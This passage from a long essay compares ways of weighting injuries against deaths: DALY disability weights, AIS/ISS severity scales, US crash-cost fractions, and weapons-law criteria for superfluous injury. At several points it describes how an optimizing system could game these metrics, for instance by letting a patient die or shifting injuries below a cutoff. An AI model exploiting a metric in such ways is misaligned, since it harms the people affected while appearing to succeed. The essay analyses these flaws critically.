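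Negative values are also dangerous because if a measure scores someone's remaining life below zero, their death improves the score, and a system could treat killing them as a benefit. Turner and colleagues note that even without negative values, QALYs assign less value to extending the life of someone in poor health, and raise the same ethical concerns about DALYs. Saving the life of someone who has lost a leg prevents 40 lost years but leaves 1.56 DALYs of disability, so it counts slightly less than saving someone with both legs.

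### What a few words can do

Salomon and colleagues recalculated the weights of 185 conditions whose descriptions had not changed since the 2010 edition. The old and new weights correlated at 0.992, and 80% of them differed by less than a fifth. They also rewrote the descriptions of 30 other conditions, sometimes because the old text had left out something important, and a few of those weights changed enormously.

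| Condition | 2010 weight and interval | 2013 weight | What the new description added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spinal injury below the neck, treated | 0.047 (0.028–0.072) | 0.296 | Incontinence |
| Spinal injury at the neck, treated | 0.369 (0.243–0.513) | 0.589 | Incontinence |
| Complete hearing loss | 0.033 (0.020–0.052) | 0.215 | Difficulty communicating with and relating to others |

If the traffic plans caused spinal injuries below the neck instead of lost legs, the 2010 weight would favor Plan B, with 964 DALYs to Plan A's 988. The 2013 weight would favor Plan A, with 1,984 DALYs to Plan B's 3,952. The injury was the same in both editions, but its description had changed.

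All three new weights lie outside the old intervals. Those intervals reflected uncertainty in the survey results but not the effect of describing the condition differently. The interval of 0.023 to 0.059 for a lost leg has the same limitation, so the true uncertainty is probably greater.

The 2010 weights also contained an inconsistency that an optimizer could have exploited. *gbds 2010 disability weights*, an online copy of the table, gives 0.13 for the loss of one arm and 0.044 for the loss of both arms with treatment. The two rows are not quite comparable, because the first covers both treated and untreated people, but a system using the table as written could have improved its score by causing a one-armed person to lose the other arm and then receive treatment. The 2013 edition separated treated from untreated cases and, with treatment, gave 0.039 for the loss of one arm and 0.123 for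 the loss of both.

Later editions seem to have kept the weights largely as they were, though this is hard to confirm. The official table from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), which coordinates the GBD, is *Global Burden of Disease Study 2021 (GBD 2021) Disability Weights*. It covers 440 health states, including combinations. For the 2023 edition, Hay and colleagues followed the 2021 methods closely and mention no new weights in their summary of changes. IHME's *Global Burden of Disease Study 2023 (GBD 2023) Data Resources* lists no new table. A city should still check the current figure for a lost leg before relying on 0.039, and commit to one table in advance. Turner and colleagues report that some studies still use outdated weights, or ones the GBD never adopted.

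### What injured people report

In *Disability weights based on patient-reported data from a multinational injury cohort*, Gabbe, Lyons and colleagues (2016) weighted injuries using patients' own reports instead of surveys of the public, which ask people to judge injuries that most of them have never had. They pooled EQ-5D scores from 29,770 patients in Australia, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Britain and the United States, collected three, six and twelve months after the injury. Each injury's weight was the average gap between patients' scores and the normal score for people of their age and sex.

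Among patients admitted to hospital, the new weights were 1.1 to 22.2 times as high as the GBD's in 22 injury categories and lower in four, including severe brain injury and spinal injury at the neck.

| Injury | GBD 2013 | Gabbe and colleagues | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open wound | 0.006 | 0.133 | 22.2 |
| Broken hip | 0.058 | 0.281 | 4.8 |
| Spinal injury below the neck | 0.296 | 0.373 | 1.3 |
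| Spinal injury at the neck | 0.589 | 0.333 | 0.6 |
| Severe brain injury | 0.637 | 0.194 | 0.3 |

The two sets of weights lead to opposite decisions. For injuries that last equally long, a system using the GBD's weights would accept ten broken hips to prevent one severe brain injury, while a system using the patients' weights would not accept even one broken hip.

Most of the new weights were higher. Adaptation, a common objection to patients' reports, cannot explain this, because people who adapt to a disability come to understate it. Gabbe and colleagues suggest that the public overestimates the loss from some very severe injuries because a short description cannot convey how much outcomes vary. For common injuries such as fractures, the public may not realise how long the effects last.

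Some of the new weights may be too high. Gabbe and colleagues classified each patient by their main injury, so the effects of other injuries counted towards the main injury's weight. They also assumed that disability remaining after a year would last for life, though some patients continue to improve. Severity made a large difference too. A broken thigh had a weight of 0.263 among patients admitted to hospital and about zero among those treated only in an emergency department. The highest ratio, for open wounds, compares the new weight with a GBD weight intended for short-term effects.

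Only 13 patients in the study had lost one leg, too few to estimate a new weight. The weight for a lost leg would have to rise by 28% to reach the break-even point, and the weights for 19 of the 26 injuries that Gabbe and colleagues could compare rose by more than that. This evidence is indirect, because amputation may be more like the severe injuries whose weights fell, but on balance it makes the DALY result for Plan B look weaker than it does from the survey interval alone.

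### Blindness and the meaning of health

Blindness has a weight of 0.187 in the 2013 table, almost the same as moderate diarrhoea while it lasts (0.188) and less than complete deafness (0.215). At that weight, it takes six people going blind for 40 years to outweigh one death with 40 years of life lost. Severe visual impairment has a weight of 0.184, only 0.003 less than blindness, so more than 300 people with very poor sight could go completely blind before the added harm equalled one such death.

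Critics have long considered the weight for blindness too low. Defenders reply that the GBD measures loss of health, not loss of welfare. A blind person can be in excellent health, even if the world makes their life harder. Turner and colleagues explain that the weights since 2010 are not meant to reflect anyone's quality of life or worth, or the stigma attached to a condition. This lets the GBD use the same weights everywhere and give blindness a low weight without implying that a blind person's life is worth less.

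The health economist Erik Nord criticized the weights on two grounds in a 2013 article, cited by Salomon and colleagues, subtitled "unclear meaning and overstatement of international agreement". The first is that it is unclear what people mean when they call one person healthier than another. This matters because the weight for deafness rose more than sixfold once the revised description mentioned difficulty relating to other people. If social isolation is part of health, it is hard to see why the other social effects of a disability are not.

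The second complaint concerns the finding that people in very different countries gave similar answers. Turner and colleagues report the argument that people agreed because the question was narrow, and that they might disagree much more about how far a condition damages someone's life. Being blind may be much worse in a country with few services than in a rich one. *Escaping the metric-driven governance trap in global health* cites a household survey in Cape Town that produced weights significantly different from the GBD's.

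The defence works well for the GBD's original purpose of comparing the burden of disease between countries, but less well for a city deciding whom to put at risk. Residents who object to losing their sight or a leg are thinking of their jobs, independence and the things they enjoy, as well as their health. If the weights exclude those losses by design, a system that minimises DALYs will undercount the harm from disabling injuries.

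### What no disability weight covers

DALYs leave out some losses because they are assigned only to the person who dies or becomes ill. A death counts as 40 DALYs whether the victim leaves behind four children or nobody. Grief counts only if it turns into a condition with its own disability weight, such as a severe depressive episode (0.658). Even then, the GBD would normally count it under depression instead of road injuries. If the city judged its traffic system only by DALYs from road injuries, the total would leave out a bereaved parent's depression. It would also leave out an amputee's later suicide, which the GBD would count as self-harm.

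Disability-adjusted life years also undercount fear. A short-term open wound has a disability weight of 0.006, so a stab wound that heals in a month counts as about four hours of healthy life lost. About 81,000 such stabbings would equal one death with 40 years of life lost. This count excludes the victims' terror, unless it develops into an anxiety disorder, and the fear of other people who become afraid to go out.

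DALYs do not count loss of dignity separately. A month in hospital counts for the same number of DALYs whether the staff treat the patient with respect or humiliate them, provided the patient's health is the same.

Finally, the weights do not depend on who caused the harm. The researchers deliberately left the causes of conditions out of their surveys, except for disorders caused by illegal drugs. Those disorders received higher weights than in other studies, and the researchers suspect that naming the drugs was part of the reason. Leaving out causes makes sense for measuring health, but it gives the same weight to a leg lost in an unforeseeable crash, a leg amputated by a torturer and a leg lost because a traffic system chose Plan B. A city that thinks these harms differ must record the cause separately, because changing the weight of a lost leg would change all three equally.

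## Injury severity scales

Hospitals and road-safety agencies grade the injuries of crash victims, and a city could use their grades as its severity categories. Most of them use the Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS), which first appeared in 1971 to classify injuries from traffic accidents. The 2015 edition has more than 2,000 terms, according to *Trauma scoring systems for evaluating trauma center triage criteria in older adults*. A trained coder reads the patient's records, finds the matching term and copies its code. The code for losing both legs at or above the knee, for example, is 811012.5, where the six digits before the point identify the injury and the digit after it is the grade.

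| Grade | Name | Threat to life | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minor | | Graze, sprained finger |
| 2 | Moderate | | Lost finger or toe, concussion with less than 15 minutes unconscious |
| 3 | Serious | Not life-threatening | Lost hand, foot or arm, several broken ribs |
| 4 | Severe | Life-threatening | Crushed leg, ruptured spleen |
| 5 | Critical | Survival uncertain | Severed spinal cord, extensive burns |
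| 6 | Maximal | Untreatable | Penetrating wound to the brain stem |

Most of the examples come from the FAA's guidance on valuing injuries, and the wording on threat to life comes from *Which Risk Factors Predict Knee Ligament Injuries in Severely Injured Patients?*.

A person's highest grade is their Maximum AIS, or MAIS. Someone with no injury has a MAIS of 0. A driver with a crushed leg has a MAIS of 4, whether or not they also lost a hand in the same crash.

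### Several injuries in one person

The Injury Severity Score (ISS) takes account of more than the worst injury. It divides the body into six regions: head and neck, face, chest, abdomen, limbs and pelvis, and skin. The coder finds the highest grade in each of the three worst-hit regions and adds the squares:

ISS = *a*² + *b*² + *c*²

Injury Severity Scores run from 1 to 75, and doctors typically call 16 or more severe trauma, according to *Physical functionality two years after major trauma*. A single grade 4 injury scores 16. The New Injury Severity Score (NISS) uses the same formula but takes the three worst injuries wherever they are in the body.

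Suppose a motorcyclist has a crushed leg (grade 4), has lost the other foot (grade 3) and a hand (grade 3), and was unconscious for five minutes (grade 2).

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MAIS | Highest grade | 4 |
| ISS | 4² for the limbs + 2² for the head | 20 |
| NISS | 4² + 3² + 3² | 34 |

All the limbs belong to one region, so the ISS counts the crushed leg and ignores the missing hand and foot. A motorcyclist with the same crushed leg and concussion who kept the hand and foot would also score 20. A passenger with a ruptured spleen and the same concussion would get the same score, but might recover completely. A system told to minimise the ISS would have no reason to protect the remaining limbs of anyone who already had a crushed leg. The NISS fixes most of this, but it counts only the three most severe injuries, so here it ignores the concussion.

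Doctors use both scores largely to judge a patient's chances of survival, and neither was meant to measure disability. *Impact of Adapting the Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS)-2005 from AIS-1998* notes that the most common formula for predicting survival after trauma uses the ISS as an input.

### Threat to life and lasting disability

The FAA says that the nonfatal grades of the Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS) are based primarily on threat to life, and the examples are consistent with this. Losing a finger has the same grade as a short concussion, and losing a foot has the same grade as several broken ribs, which usually heal. The scale was supposed to reflect more than the danger of dying. *Impact of Adapting the Abbreviated Injury Scale* lists permanent impairment, tissue damage and length of treatment among its original dimensions.

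The coding rules also leave out some lost limbs. In the *AIS 2005/2008 Update Dictionary* (2019), "amputation" means one caused by the injury itself, not by a surgeon. If a surgeon later removes a driver's crushed leg, the record still shows a crushed leg. Palmer and Hestnes, in *Summary of changes made between Abbreviated Injury Scale 2005 and Abbreviated Injury*, give the same rule for burns, where a later amputation counts as treatment. This is sensible if the aim is to describe the crash separately from the hospital's decisions. But a city that used AIS codes to count lost legs would miss every leg amputated by a surgeon.

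Whiplash is probably the most common injury that the grades understate. A strained neck without a fracture is grade 1, the same as a graze. Elrud, Friberg and colleagues followed 14,363 people who reported whiplash to the Swedish insurer Folksam after crashes between 2001 and 2013 (*Long-term whiplash-associated disorders, sickness absence, and disability pension following rear-end car crashes*, 2026). In Sweden, if someone has not recovered within two years, a specialist doctor decides whether the crash was the cause and rates the loss of function from 0 to 99%. In the study, 12.2% of the women and 8.7% of the men had a permanent impairment of at least 1%. Elrud and colleagues also seem to cite an earlier finding that whiplash accounts for more than half of the car injuries that cause permanent impairment, though their wording is ambiguous.

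Many of these impairments may be slight. Among people not already on a disability pension when they crashed, only 1.4% of the women and 1.2% of the men were missing more than 90 days of work a year with a whiplash diagnosis two years later. The study also omits people with a stiff neck who never made a claim, so the share of all whiplash injuries that become permanent is presumably lower than in the study.

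Another set of Swedish figures suggests the opposite. *Severity of injuries in different modes of transport* estimated the years lived with disability, the non-fatal component of the DALY, from injuries in Sweden between 2007 and 2011.

| AIS grade | Injuries | Average years with disability | Median | Share of all years with disability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71,170 | 0.012 | 0.003 | 2.7% |
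| 2 | 45,620 | 0.107 | 0.020 | 14.9% |
| 3 | 5,688 | 3.32 | 0.052 | 57.8% |
| 4 | 391 | 9.83 | 5.75 | 11.8% |
| 5 | 205 | 18.0 | 17.3 | 11.3% |

On these figures, grade 1 injuries hardly matter. Folksam's figures count everyone with an impairment of 1% or more equally, while years with disability give more weight to worse cases, but this can explain only part of the difference. If Folksam's percentages work like disability weights, a permanent 1% impairment over 40 years comes to 0.4 years with disability, and one such case in every 33 minor injuries would account for the entire grade 1 average. The estimate therefore includes almost no lasting whiplash, presumably because it gives neck strains a short standard duration. Folksam's figures are better evidence that the symptoms last because doctors assessed individual patients, although those patients had money at stake.

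The grade 3 figures are more troubling for a city that wants to use the scale. Half of these injuries take away less than 0.052 years of full health, or about 19 days, yet the average loss is 64 times the median. A fairly small number of people with lasting disabilities must account for most of the total. A system could therefore cause a great deal of harm by replacing injuries that heal with permanent ones, without changing the number of people at any grade.

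### Killed or seriously injured

Many official targets reduce the scale to a single threshold. Britain counts people killed or seriously injured, and the European Union counts people with a MAIS of 3 or above.

Adding deaths and serious injuries together gives both the same weight. Plan A then scores 120 and Plan B scores 310, so this measure strongly favors Plan A. Among the 26 plans in the longer list, the lowest total is 100, reached with either 25 deaths and 75 lost legs or 24 deaths and 76 lost legs. A system judged by this total would let someone die to spare two people from losing a leg. This is the opposite mistake from counting only deaths, and an odd result for a measure that governments use to encourage road safety.

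The European Union avoids this by keeping separate totals for deaths and serious injuries. Its earlier road-safety targets covered only deaths. Member states agreed on the MAIS 3 definition of serious injury in 2013 and committed to a target for serious injuries in 2017. The present goal is to halve both deaths and serious injuries from 2019 levels by 2030, according to the European Commission's *Report on the Implementation of the EU Road Safety Policy Framework* (2026). About 19,400 people died on EU roads in 2025, 3% fewer than the year before, and around 100,000 were seriously injured, according to FERSI's *New Publication from ERSO* (2026).

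The figure for deaths is more reliable than the figure for serious injuries. The Commission reports that deaths fell by 12% between 2019 and 2024 and names the countries on course to halve them, but its section on progress gives no trend for serious injuries. That trend is hard to get because an AIS grade requires a detailed review of hospital documents, whereas a police officer can record a death. *Identification of major trauma using the simplified abbreviated injury scale* describes AIS coding as complex enough to need specifically trained staff, and tests a simpler chart for people without that training.

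The Commission also says that these 100,000 people have injuries that fundamentally alter the course of their lives, which is true of many of them. But if the figure uses the MAIS 3 definition, it probably includes many people like the typical grade 3 patient in Sweden, who lost the equivalent of 19 days. It would also exclude anyone whose only injury was whiplash, even if they never recovered.

Counting only injuries above a severity cutoff gives an optimizer a reason to move injuries just below it. Suppose a new road layout prevents 100 grade 3 injuries but causes 300 grade 2 injuries to other people. The number of people at MAIS 3 or above falls by 100, but on the US transport department's weights, the harm rises from the equivalent of 10.5 deaths to 14.1. If a better car seat instead turns one person's grade 3 injury into a grade 2 injury, that person is better off and no harm has been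 shifted. Moving injuries below the cutoff is harm shifting when the extra injuries below it are worse in total than the ones prevented above it.

Revising the scale can also change which injuries count as serious. Palmer and Hestnes list 80 changes that the scale's publishers made between the 2005 edition and its 2008 update. One of them raised an open fracture on both sides of the ankle from grade 2 to grade 3. A country that adopted the update would have recorded a higher number of serious injuries even if its roads were no more dangerous, as happened when English police forces changed how they judged severity. A city should therefore use the same edition for the duration of a target, or regrade old cases whenever it changes editions.

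### What each grade is worth

The table below gives the US weight for each grade as a fraction of a death. The fractions are those used in *Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration Crash Cost Methodology 2025* (2025), which explains how the US regulator of trucks and buses calculates the cost of crashes. The dollar values are those fractions of $14.2 million, the US Department of Transportation's current figure for a death.

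| MAIS | Fraction of a death | Injuries per death | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003 | 333 | $42,600 |
| 2 | 0.047 | 21.3 | $667,400 |
| 3 | 0.105 | 9.5 | $1,491,000 |
| 4 | 0.266 | 3.8 | $3,777,200 |
| 5 | 0.593 | 1.7 | $8,420,600 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | $14,200,000 |

The U.S. Department of Transportation's 2011 guidance gave the same six fractions, taken from a 2010 study of the quality-adjusted life years lost to injuries, so the weights of injuries relative to deaths have not changed since.

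The weight for grade 1 averages whiplash with other minor injuries and treats 333 of them as equal to one death. If all 333 were whiplash cases like Folksam's, about 35 people would have a permanent impairment, whereas none would if all were grazes. The weight may be fair for the mixture of minor injuries that crashes normally cause, but an optimizer can change that mixture.

To apply the fractions to the traffic plans, the city needs to know what grade losing a leg is. Palmer and Hestnes show that the 2008 update added a grade 5 code for losing both legs at or above the knee. The closest code in the 1998 edition was grade 4, which suggests that losing one leg above the knee is grade 4. Losing a leg below the knee is more like losing a foot, which is grade 3.

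Plan A is better at either grade, the reverse of the DALY verdict. The best choice on the longer menu changes even more.

| Weight of a lost leg | Best of the 26 plans |
|---|---|
| 0.039 (DALYs, treated) | 12 deaths, 244 lost legs |
| 0.105 (grade 3) | 20 deaths, 100 lost legs (Plan A) |
| 0.266 (grade 4) | 23 deaths, 79 lost legs |

Swedish figures suggest that American officials and health statisticians give serious injuries similar weight. An average grade 3 injury in Sweden led to 3.32 years with disability, or 0.083 of a death with 40 years of life lost, which is fairly close to the American 0.105. The two methods differ mostly in how they weigh a lost leg. The American method gives it the average weight of its grade, while the DALY method weighs it separately and counts 40 years with an artificial leg as 1.56 years, less than half the grade 3 average. Reducing 0.105 in that proportion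 gives about 0.049, which puts Plan B slightly ahead.

The case for Plan A therefore depends on whether losing a leg is at least about half as bad as the average grade 3 injury. Most people would probably say it is, since the average includes thousands of injuries that heal within weeks. But the AIS fractions cannot be used to determine this, since nobody derived them for legs in particular.

Cruder categories make the averaging worse. Aviation accident reports often record only whether an injury was "serious" or "minor", so the FAA values every serious injury at 0.253 of a death, the plain average of grades 2 to 5. Losing a toe counts as much as a severed spinal cord. The plain average also treats the four grades as equally common, but almost 88% of the injuries in those grades in the Swedish figures were grade 2. Weighting the grades by frequency would lower the average to about 0.057.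 Serious injuries in plane crashes may well be more severe on average, but a city that used the FAA's flat rate for its roads would probably overvalue most of its serious injuries and badly undervalue the worst.

Road data have a similar weakness. American police sort injuries by a five-letter code known as KABCO: killed (K), incapacitating (A), non-incapacitating (B), possible (C) and property damage only (O). To estimate how many people were injured at each MAIS level, FMCSA multiplies the police counts by fixed conversion rates. If a new type of barrier caused drivers to lose legs instead of breaking them, police would probably mark both injuries as incapacitating, so the estimated number of people at each level would stay the same.

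FMCSA gives a person with several injuries only one grade, so the motorcyclist with the crushed leg counts as 0.266 of a death and the lost hand and foot add nothing. The FAA recommends adding up the values of all the person's injuries when the data allow it, which gives 0.523 for the motorcyclist. Every injury then counts, but two grade 5 injuries add up to 1.186, more than a death, so a system that minimised the total could improve its score by letting the patient die. A city can prevent this by combining the fractions multiplicatively, as the Global Burden of Disease study does with disability weights. Two grade 5 injuries would then count as 0.834.

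### Scales for lasting function

Researchers have tried to add the disability information that the AIS lacks. The Injury Impairment Scale gives each AIS injury a second grade, from 0 to 6, for the impairment a patient is likely to have one year later. *The burden of road traffic accidents in a French Departement* explains that 35 experts agreed on the grades, taking into account mobility, thinking, appearance, the senses, sexual function and pain. The 2008 update of the AIS printed a predicted score on the Functional Capacity Index beside most of its codes.

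Both scales are easy to use because a coder can look up the grade on the day of the crash. They would let a city distinguish a lost foot from broken ribs. But they predict what usually happens after an injury, so they cannot show whether this year's patients recovered. If the city closed its rehabilitation clinics, the predicted impairment would stay the same while the real impairment got worse.

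The alternative is to ask the patients. Van der Wal, Collot d'Escury and colleagues (2025), in *Development of a set of patient-centred outcome measures*, present what they believe is the first internationally agreed list of outcomes to track after major injury. A group of 28 experts and patient representatives from 11 countries voted on the list over three rounds, and most items needed at least 80% support. Patients report 22 of the 26 outcomes and clinicians report the other four. The outcomes cover general health, functioning, mental health and clinical results. Hospitals should collect the data as soon as possible after the injury and again after six and twelve months. Earlier studies of major injury typically looked only at survival or short-term recovery, according to Monash University's *The Lancet publishes ICHOM Major Injury Outcome Set*.

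A deaths-only measure would miss nearly everything on this list, but the list was designed for comparing hospitals, and a city would have to adapt it. It covers adults with an ISS of 9 or more. One grade 3 injury qualifies, but two grade 2 injuries in different regions score only 8 and do not, and a strained neck scores 1. Follow-up ends after a year, before Swedish doctors would judge whether an injury was permanent. The list also has no weights for comparing its outcomes, so it cannot rank Plan A against Plan B. A city would do better to follow a random sample of everyone hurt on its roads, including people with minor injuries, for at least two or three years. It could use the results to correct the weight of each injury and keep using AIS codes for its yearly figures.

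Even basic records of disability are rare in wars. *Epidemiology of Injuries Sustained by Civilians and Local Combatants* (Wild, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 49 reports on 58,578 patients wounded in conflicts since 2001. Thirty-seven gave the number of deaths, and 18 gave some form of Injury Severity Score. Only one recorded how well patients could function when they left hospital, and none followed them afterwards. The nine reports that counted traumatic amputations listed 3,182, almost as many as the 3,293 hospital deaths in the whole review.

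## Weapons law and forbidden kinds of injury

International law allows soldiers to kill enemy soldiers in war, but it forbids some ways of injuring them. It bans the use of bullets designed to explode inside the body, poison gas, and lasers designed to blind. Blinding lasers would kill hardly anyone, so the number of deaths cannot be the reason for banning them. A general rule weighs injury against military need, and separate treaties ban particular weapons regardless of need.

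### The rule against superfluous injury

In 1863 the Russian army introduced a bullet that exploded when it hit a hard surface, and a version from 1867 also exploded on hitting a human body. The Tsar saw the danger to troops and invited other states to discuss it (Daoust, Coupland and Ishoey, 2002, *New wars, new weapons*). The talks led to the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned explosive projectiles weighing less than 400 grams.

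The preamble gave a reason that also applies to other weapons. The only legitimate aim in war is to weaken the enemy's forces, and disabling as many soldiers as possible is enough for that. A weapon exceeds this aim if it needlessly worsens the suffering of disabled men or makes their death inevitable. Greenwood, in *The law of weaponry*, calls this the first time a treaty recognized the ban on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering.

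The Hague Regulations of 1899 and 1907 turned the idea into a general rule. Only the French text is authentic, and the 1907 English translation forbade weapons "calculated to cause" unnecessary suffering, which implied that the test was the designer's intention. Article 35(2) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, corrected this by prohibiting weapons and methods of warfare "of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering". The newer wording is easier to apply because a surgeon can see the wounds a weapon causes but not its designer's intention.

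The International Court of Justice, in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, described unnecessary suffering as "a harm greater than that unavoidable to achieve legitimate military objectives". Daoust and colleagues read this as a balance between the harm a weapon does and the military need for it, so whether the suffering counts as unnecessary depends on what the weapon is for. *Towards a Determination of Which Weapons Cause "Superfluous Injury or Unnecessary Suffering"* (Coupland, 1998) accepts that a weapon that can destroy a tank is not unlawful just because it will often kill the crew, since armies need such weapons to stop tanks.

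A test like this is only as reliable as its estimate of need. Article 36 of the protocol obliges each state to review its new weapons, so the government that judges the need is usually the one that wants the weapon. Its finding does not bind other states, and Daoust and colleagues found that only a few states had a review procedure.

Some treaties avoid the need to weigh harms by banning certain weapons outright. Protocols to the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons ban lasers designed to blind and weapons that injure with fragments X-rays cannot detect. A plastic fragment probably disables a soldier no faster than a metal one, but it is harder for a surgeon to find.

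### What ordinary weapons do to people

None of these texts gives a way to measure superfluous injury. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has run hospitals in many war zones, tried to develop one in the 1990s. Its SIrUS project, short for "superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering", aimed to measure what ordinary weapons do to people and treat anything clearly worse as superfluous.

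Robin Coupland, an ICRC surgeon, made a first attempt in *The Effect of Weapons* (Coupland, 1996), using the records of 17,068 patients. The figures cover people who reached an ICRC hospital within 24 hours of being hurt.

| Cause of injury | Died in hospital | Operations per survivor | Survivors given blood | Lower limbs amputated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell, bomb or grenade fragments | 4.2% | 1.9 | 14.2% | 55 among 2,584 survivors |
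| Bullets | 4.9% | 2.1 | 16.4% | 19 among 2,311 |
| Burns | 17.2% | 1.8 | 9.7% | 0 among 72 |
| Mines | 3.9% | 2.8 | 33.3% | 859 among 2,648 |

Mines had the lowest death rate in the table, so a ranking by death rate alone would have put them last, even though their survivors lost lower limbs about 40 times as often as survivors of bullet wounds.

The project also used the Red Cross wound grades, which record the size of a wound and the damage beneath it. Giannou and Baldan (2010) define them in *War Surgery* as follows.

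| Grade | Entry and exit wounds combined | Damage inside |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 10 cm | No cavity two fingers wide, and at most a simple fracture |
| 2 | Under 10 cm | A cavity two fingers wide, or a badly shattered bone |
| 3 | 10 cm or more | A cavity two fingers wide, or a badly shattered bone |

A surgeon can grade a wound quickly and without equipment. The full Red Cross wound score adds the type of tissue hit. *Predicting surgical resource consumption and in-hospital mortality in resource-scarce conflict settings* (Muhrbeck, Osman et al., 2021) tested the full score on 1,564 patients in Pakistan and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Given one patient who needed several operations, several transfusions or an amputation, and one who did not, the score would rank the first as more severely wounded about 76% of the time. Two standard trauma scores would do so 53% and 51% of the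 time, barely better than guessing.

The grades predict death much less reliably, because a tiny hole in the wrong part of the brain or heart can kill. In Giannou and Baldan's figures for chest wounds treated in Kabul, the death rate was 4.9% for both grade 1 and grade 2 wounds.

### The four SIrUS criteria

For the project, a group of experts combined military publications with ICRC records of 26,636 weapon injuries. They studied weapons that injure by explosion or projectile and do not target a particular part of the body. These weapons killed no more than 22% of casualties in the field and no more than 5% of those who reached hospital. Fewer than 10% of those who reached hospital had grade 3 wounds. Surgeons could treat most of the wounds with well-established methods.

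The experts also listed effects that had been uncommon in the wars of the previous 50 years:

- disease, other than the results of physical wounds
- an abnormal physical or psychological state, other than the expected response to wounds
- permanent disability specific to the kind of weapon, with buried mines as the exception
- disfigurement specific to the kind of weapon
- virtually inevitable death in the field, or a high death rate in hospital
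- grade 3 wounds among those who reach hospital
- effects that a well-equipped field hospital has no proven way to treat

They condensed the list into four criteria and proposed that a weapon causes superfluous injury if its design foreseeably produces any one of them. Coupland applied the criteria to weapons that states had already banned or that faced strong opposition.

| Weapon | Specific disease, abnormal state, disability or disfigurement | Kills over 25% in the field or over 5% in hospital | Grade 3 wounds | No proven treatment |
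|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploding bullets | | Yes | Yes | |
| Dum-dum bullets, which expand on impact | | Possibly | Yes | |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Possibly | | Possibly |
| Blinding lasers | Yes | | | Yes |
| Buried antipersonnel mines | Yes | Yes | Yes | |
| Burning weapons | Possibly | Yes | | |

Every weapon in the table meets at least one criterion, but no single criterion covers them all. Blinding lasers stay within the limits on deaths and wound size, so they would have passed a measure with only those two limits.

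The numerical limits are less convincing than the list of effects. Coupland's 1996 paper proposed a limit of 7% on hospital deaths, which the project lowered to 5%. In the project's data, bullets killed 4.6% of 2,706 hospital patients, but the true rate could be from about 3.8% to 5.4%. Grade 3 wounds made up 9.9% of bullet wounds, with an interval of 9.1% to 10.7%. Another sample of ordinary rifle wounds could therefore exceed both baselines, 5% for deaths and 10% for large wounds, by chance. The criterion on large wounds, as worded, omits the 10% figure, so a strict reader could apply it to any rifle.

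The hospital figures also leave out everyone who died on the way. Coupland estimated that fewer than 10% of the casualties in these conflicts reached an ICRC hospital. If a weapon kills its worst-injured victims before they get there, its hospital death rate will look low. The project set separate limits for deaths in the field and deaths in hospital because some deaths, such as those from burns, come days or weeks after the injury.

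### Why states objected

Twenty states, including the United States, Russia and China, sent participants to an expert meeting on the project in January 2001 (Daoust, 2001, *ICRC Expert Meeting on Legal Reviews of Weapons and the SIrUS Project*). The most serious complaint was that the criteria left out military necessity. McClelland, who reviewed weapons for the British Army, writes in *The review of weapons in accordance with Article 36 of Additional Protocol* (2003) that the criteria provided "only half the equation". He argues that nobody can call an injury superfluous without knowing what the army using the weapon needed to achieve. Some participants also criticised the wound grades on medical grounds.

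The objection applies more to the original criteria than to the ICRC's 1999 proposals. Under those proposals, states would check whether a weapon had any of the listed effects by design and, if so, weigh its military usefulness against them. States would also consider whether another lawful weapon could reasonably do the same job. In that version, the medical data served only to identify which weapons needed a special justification.

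The resistance also came from a dispute over who should judge whether weapons are legal. Parks (2001), in *Annual Report on International Efforts to Prohibit Military Small Arms*, accuses the ICRC of trying to take that decision away from governments. Parks, a US Army lawyer who took part in the talks, says that military, medical and legal experts "roundly condemned" the project at meetings in 1999 and 2001, and that the ICRC then let it lapse. Daoust and colleagues, two of whom worked for the ICRC, say more mildly that the specific proposals did not gain broad acceptance at the meeting.

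Both accounts agree that states did not take up the criteria as a test. But McClelland credits the project with reviving interest in weapons reviews, and the ICRC followed the 2001 meeting with *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons, Means and Methods*. The World Medical Association backed the project in a 1998 resolution but rescinded that resolution in 2008, according to WMA (1998).

### How states came to ban blinding lasers

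States had meanwhile banned one of the weapons on the list, blinding lasers. In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland proposed a declaration against using lasers on people, but most governments thought such weapons were science fiction. The ICRC then held four meetings of experts and published their findings (Doswald-Beck, 1996, *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*). By January 1995 the United States was the only delegation to oppose a treaty outright.

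Two developments that year made the threat look real. A Chinese company advertised a portable laser for injuring enemy soldiers' eyes, and the US Army was about to buy a rifle-mounted laser that could permanently blind people up to a kilometre away. Human Rights Watch published a report on American laser weapons in May, and 51 senators and members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary in July. The United States announced its support for a ban on 1 September, and the conference adopted the protocol on 13 October.

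### May an army blind soldiers it may kill?

A soldier might reasonably ask what the ban is protecting. The case against it looks simple:

1. An army may kill enemy soldiers.
2. Death is worse than blindness.
3. Anyone who may do someone a greater harm may do them a lesser harm instead.

It seems to follow that an army may blind enemy soldiers. A US Army legal opinion drafted by Parks, reprinted in ICRC's *United States, Memorandum of Law* (1988), argued along these lines, noting that bullets, shells and mines also blind people and often kill them. It concluded that laser injury was more humane.

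The St Petersburg preamble allows armies to disable enemy soldiers but condemns weapons that make death inevitable. This suggests that armies may use weapons that might kill, which is a narrower permission than a right to kill. Coupland notes that a rifle kills only about a quarter of the people it wounds. A fair comparison therefore sets a laser's chance of blinding a soldier against a one-in-four chance of death from a rifle wound, with a lesser injury otherwise.

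To test this reply, suppose lasers blind everyone they hit and rifles kill a quarter of the soldiers they hit. Let death have a weight of 1 and blindness a weight of *w*. If we ignore the wounds of soldiers who survive being shot, a hundred soldiers hit by rifles suffer 25 deaths' worth of harm, and a hundred hit by lasers suffer 100*w*. The laser is worse only if *w* is above 0.25. The Global Burden of Disease weight for blindness is 0.187, which makes the laser the less harmful weapon. If the survivors' wounds are counted and average 0.05 each, *w* has to exceed about 0.29 for the laser to be worse.

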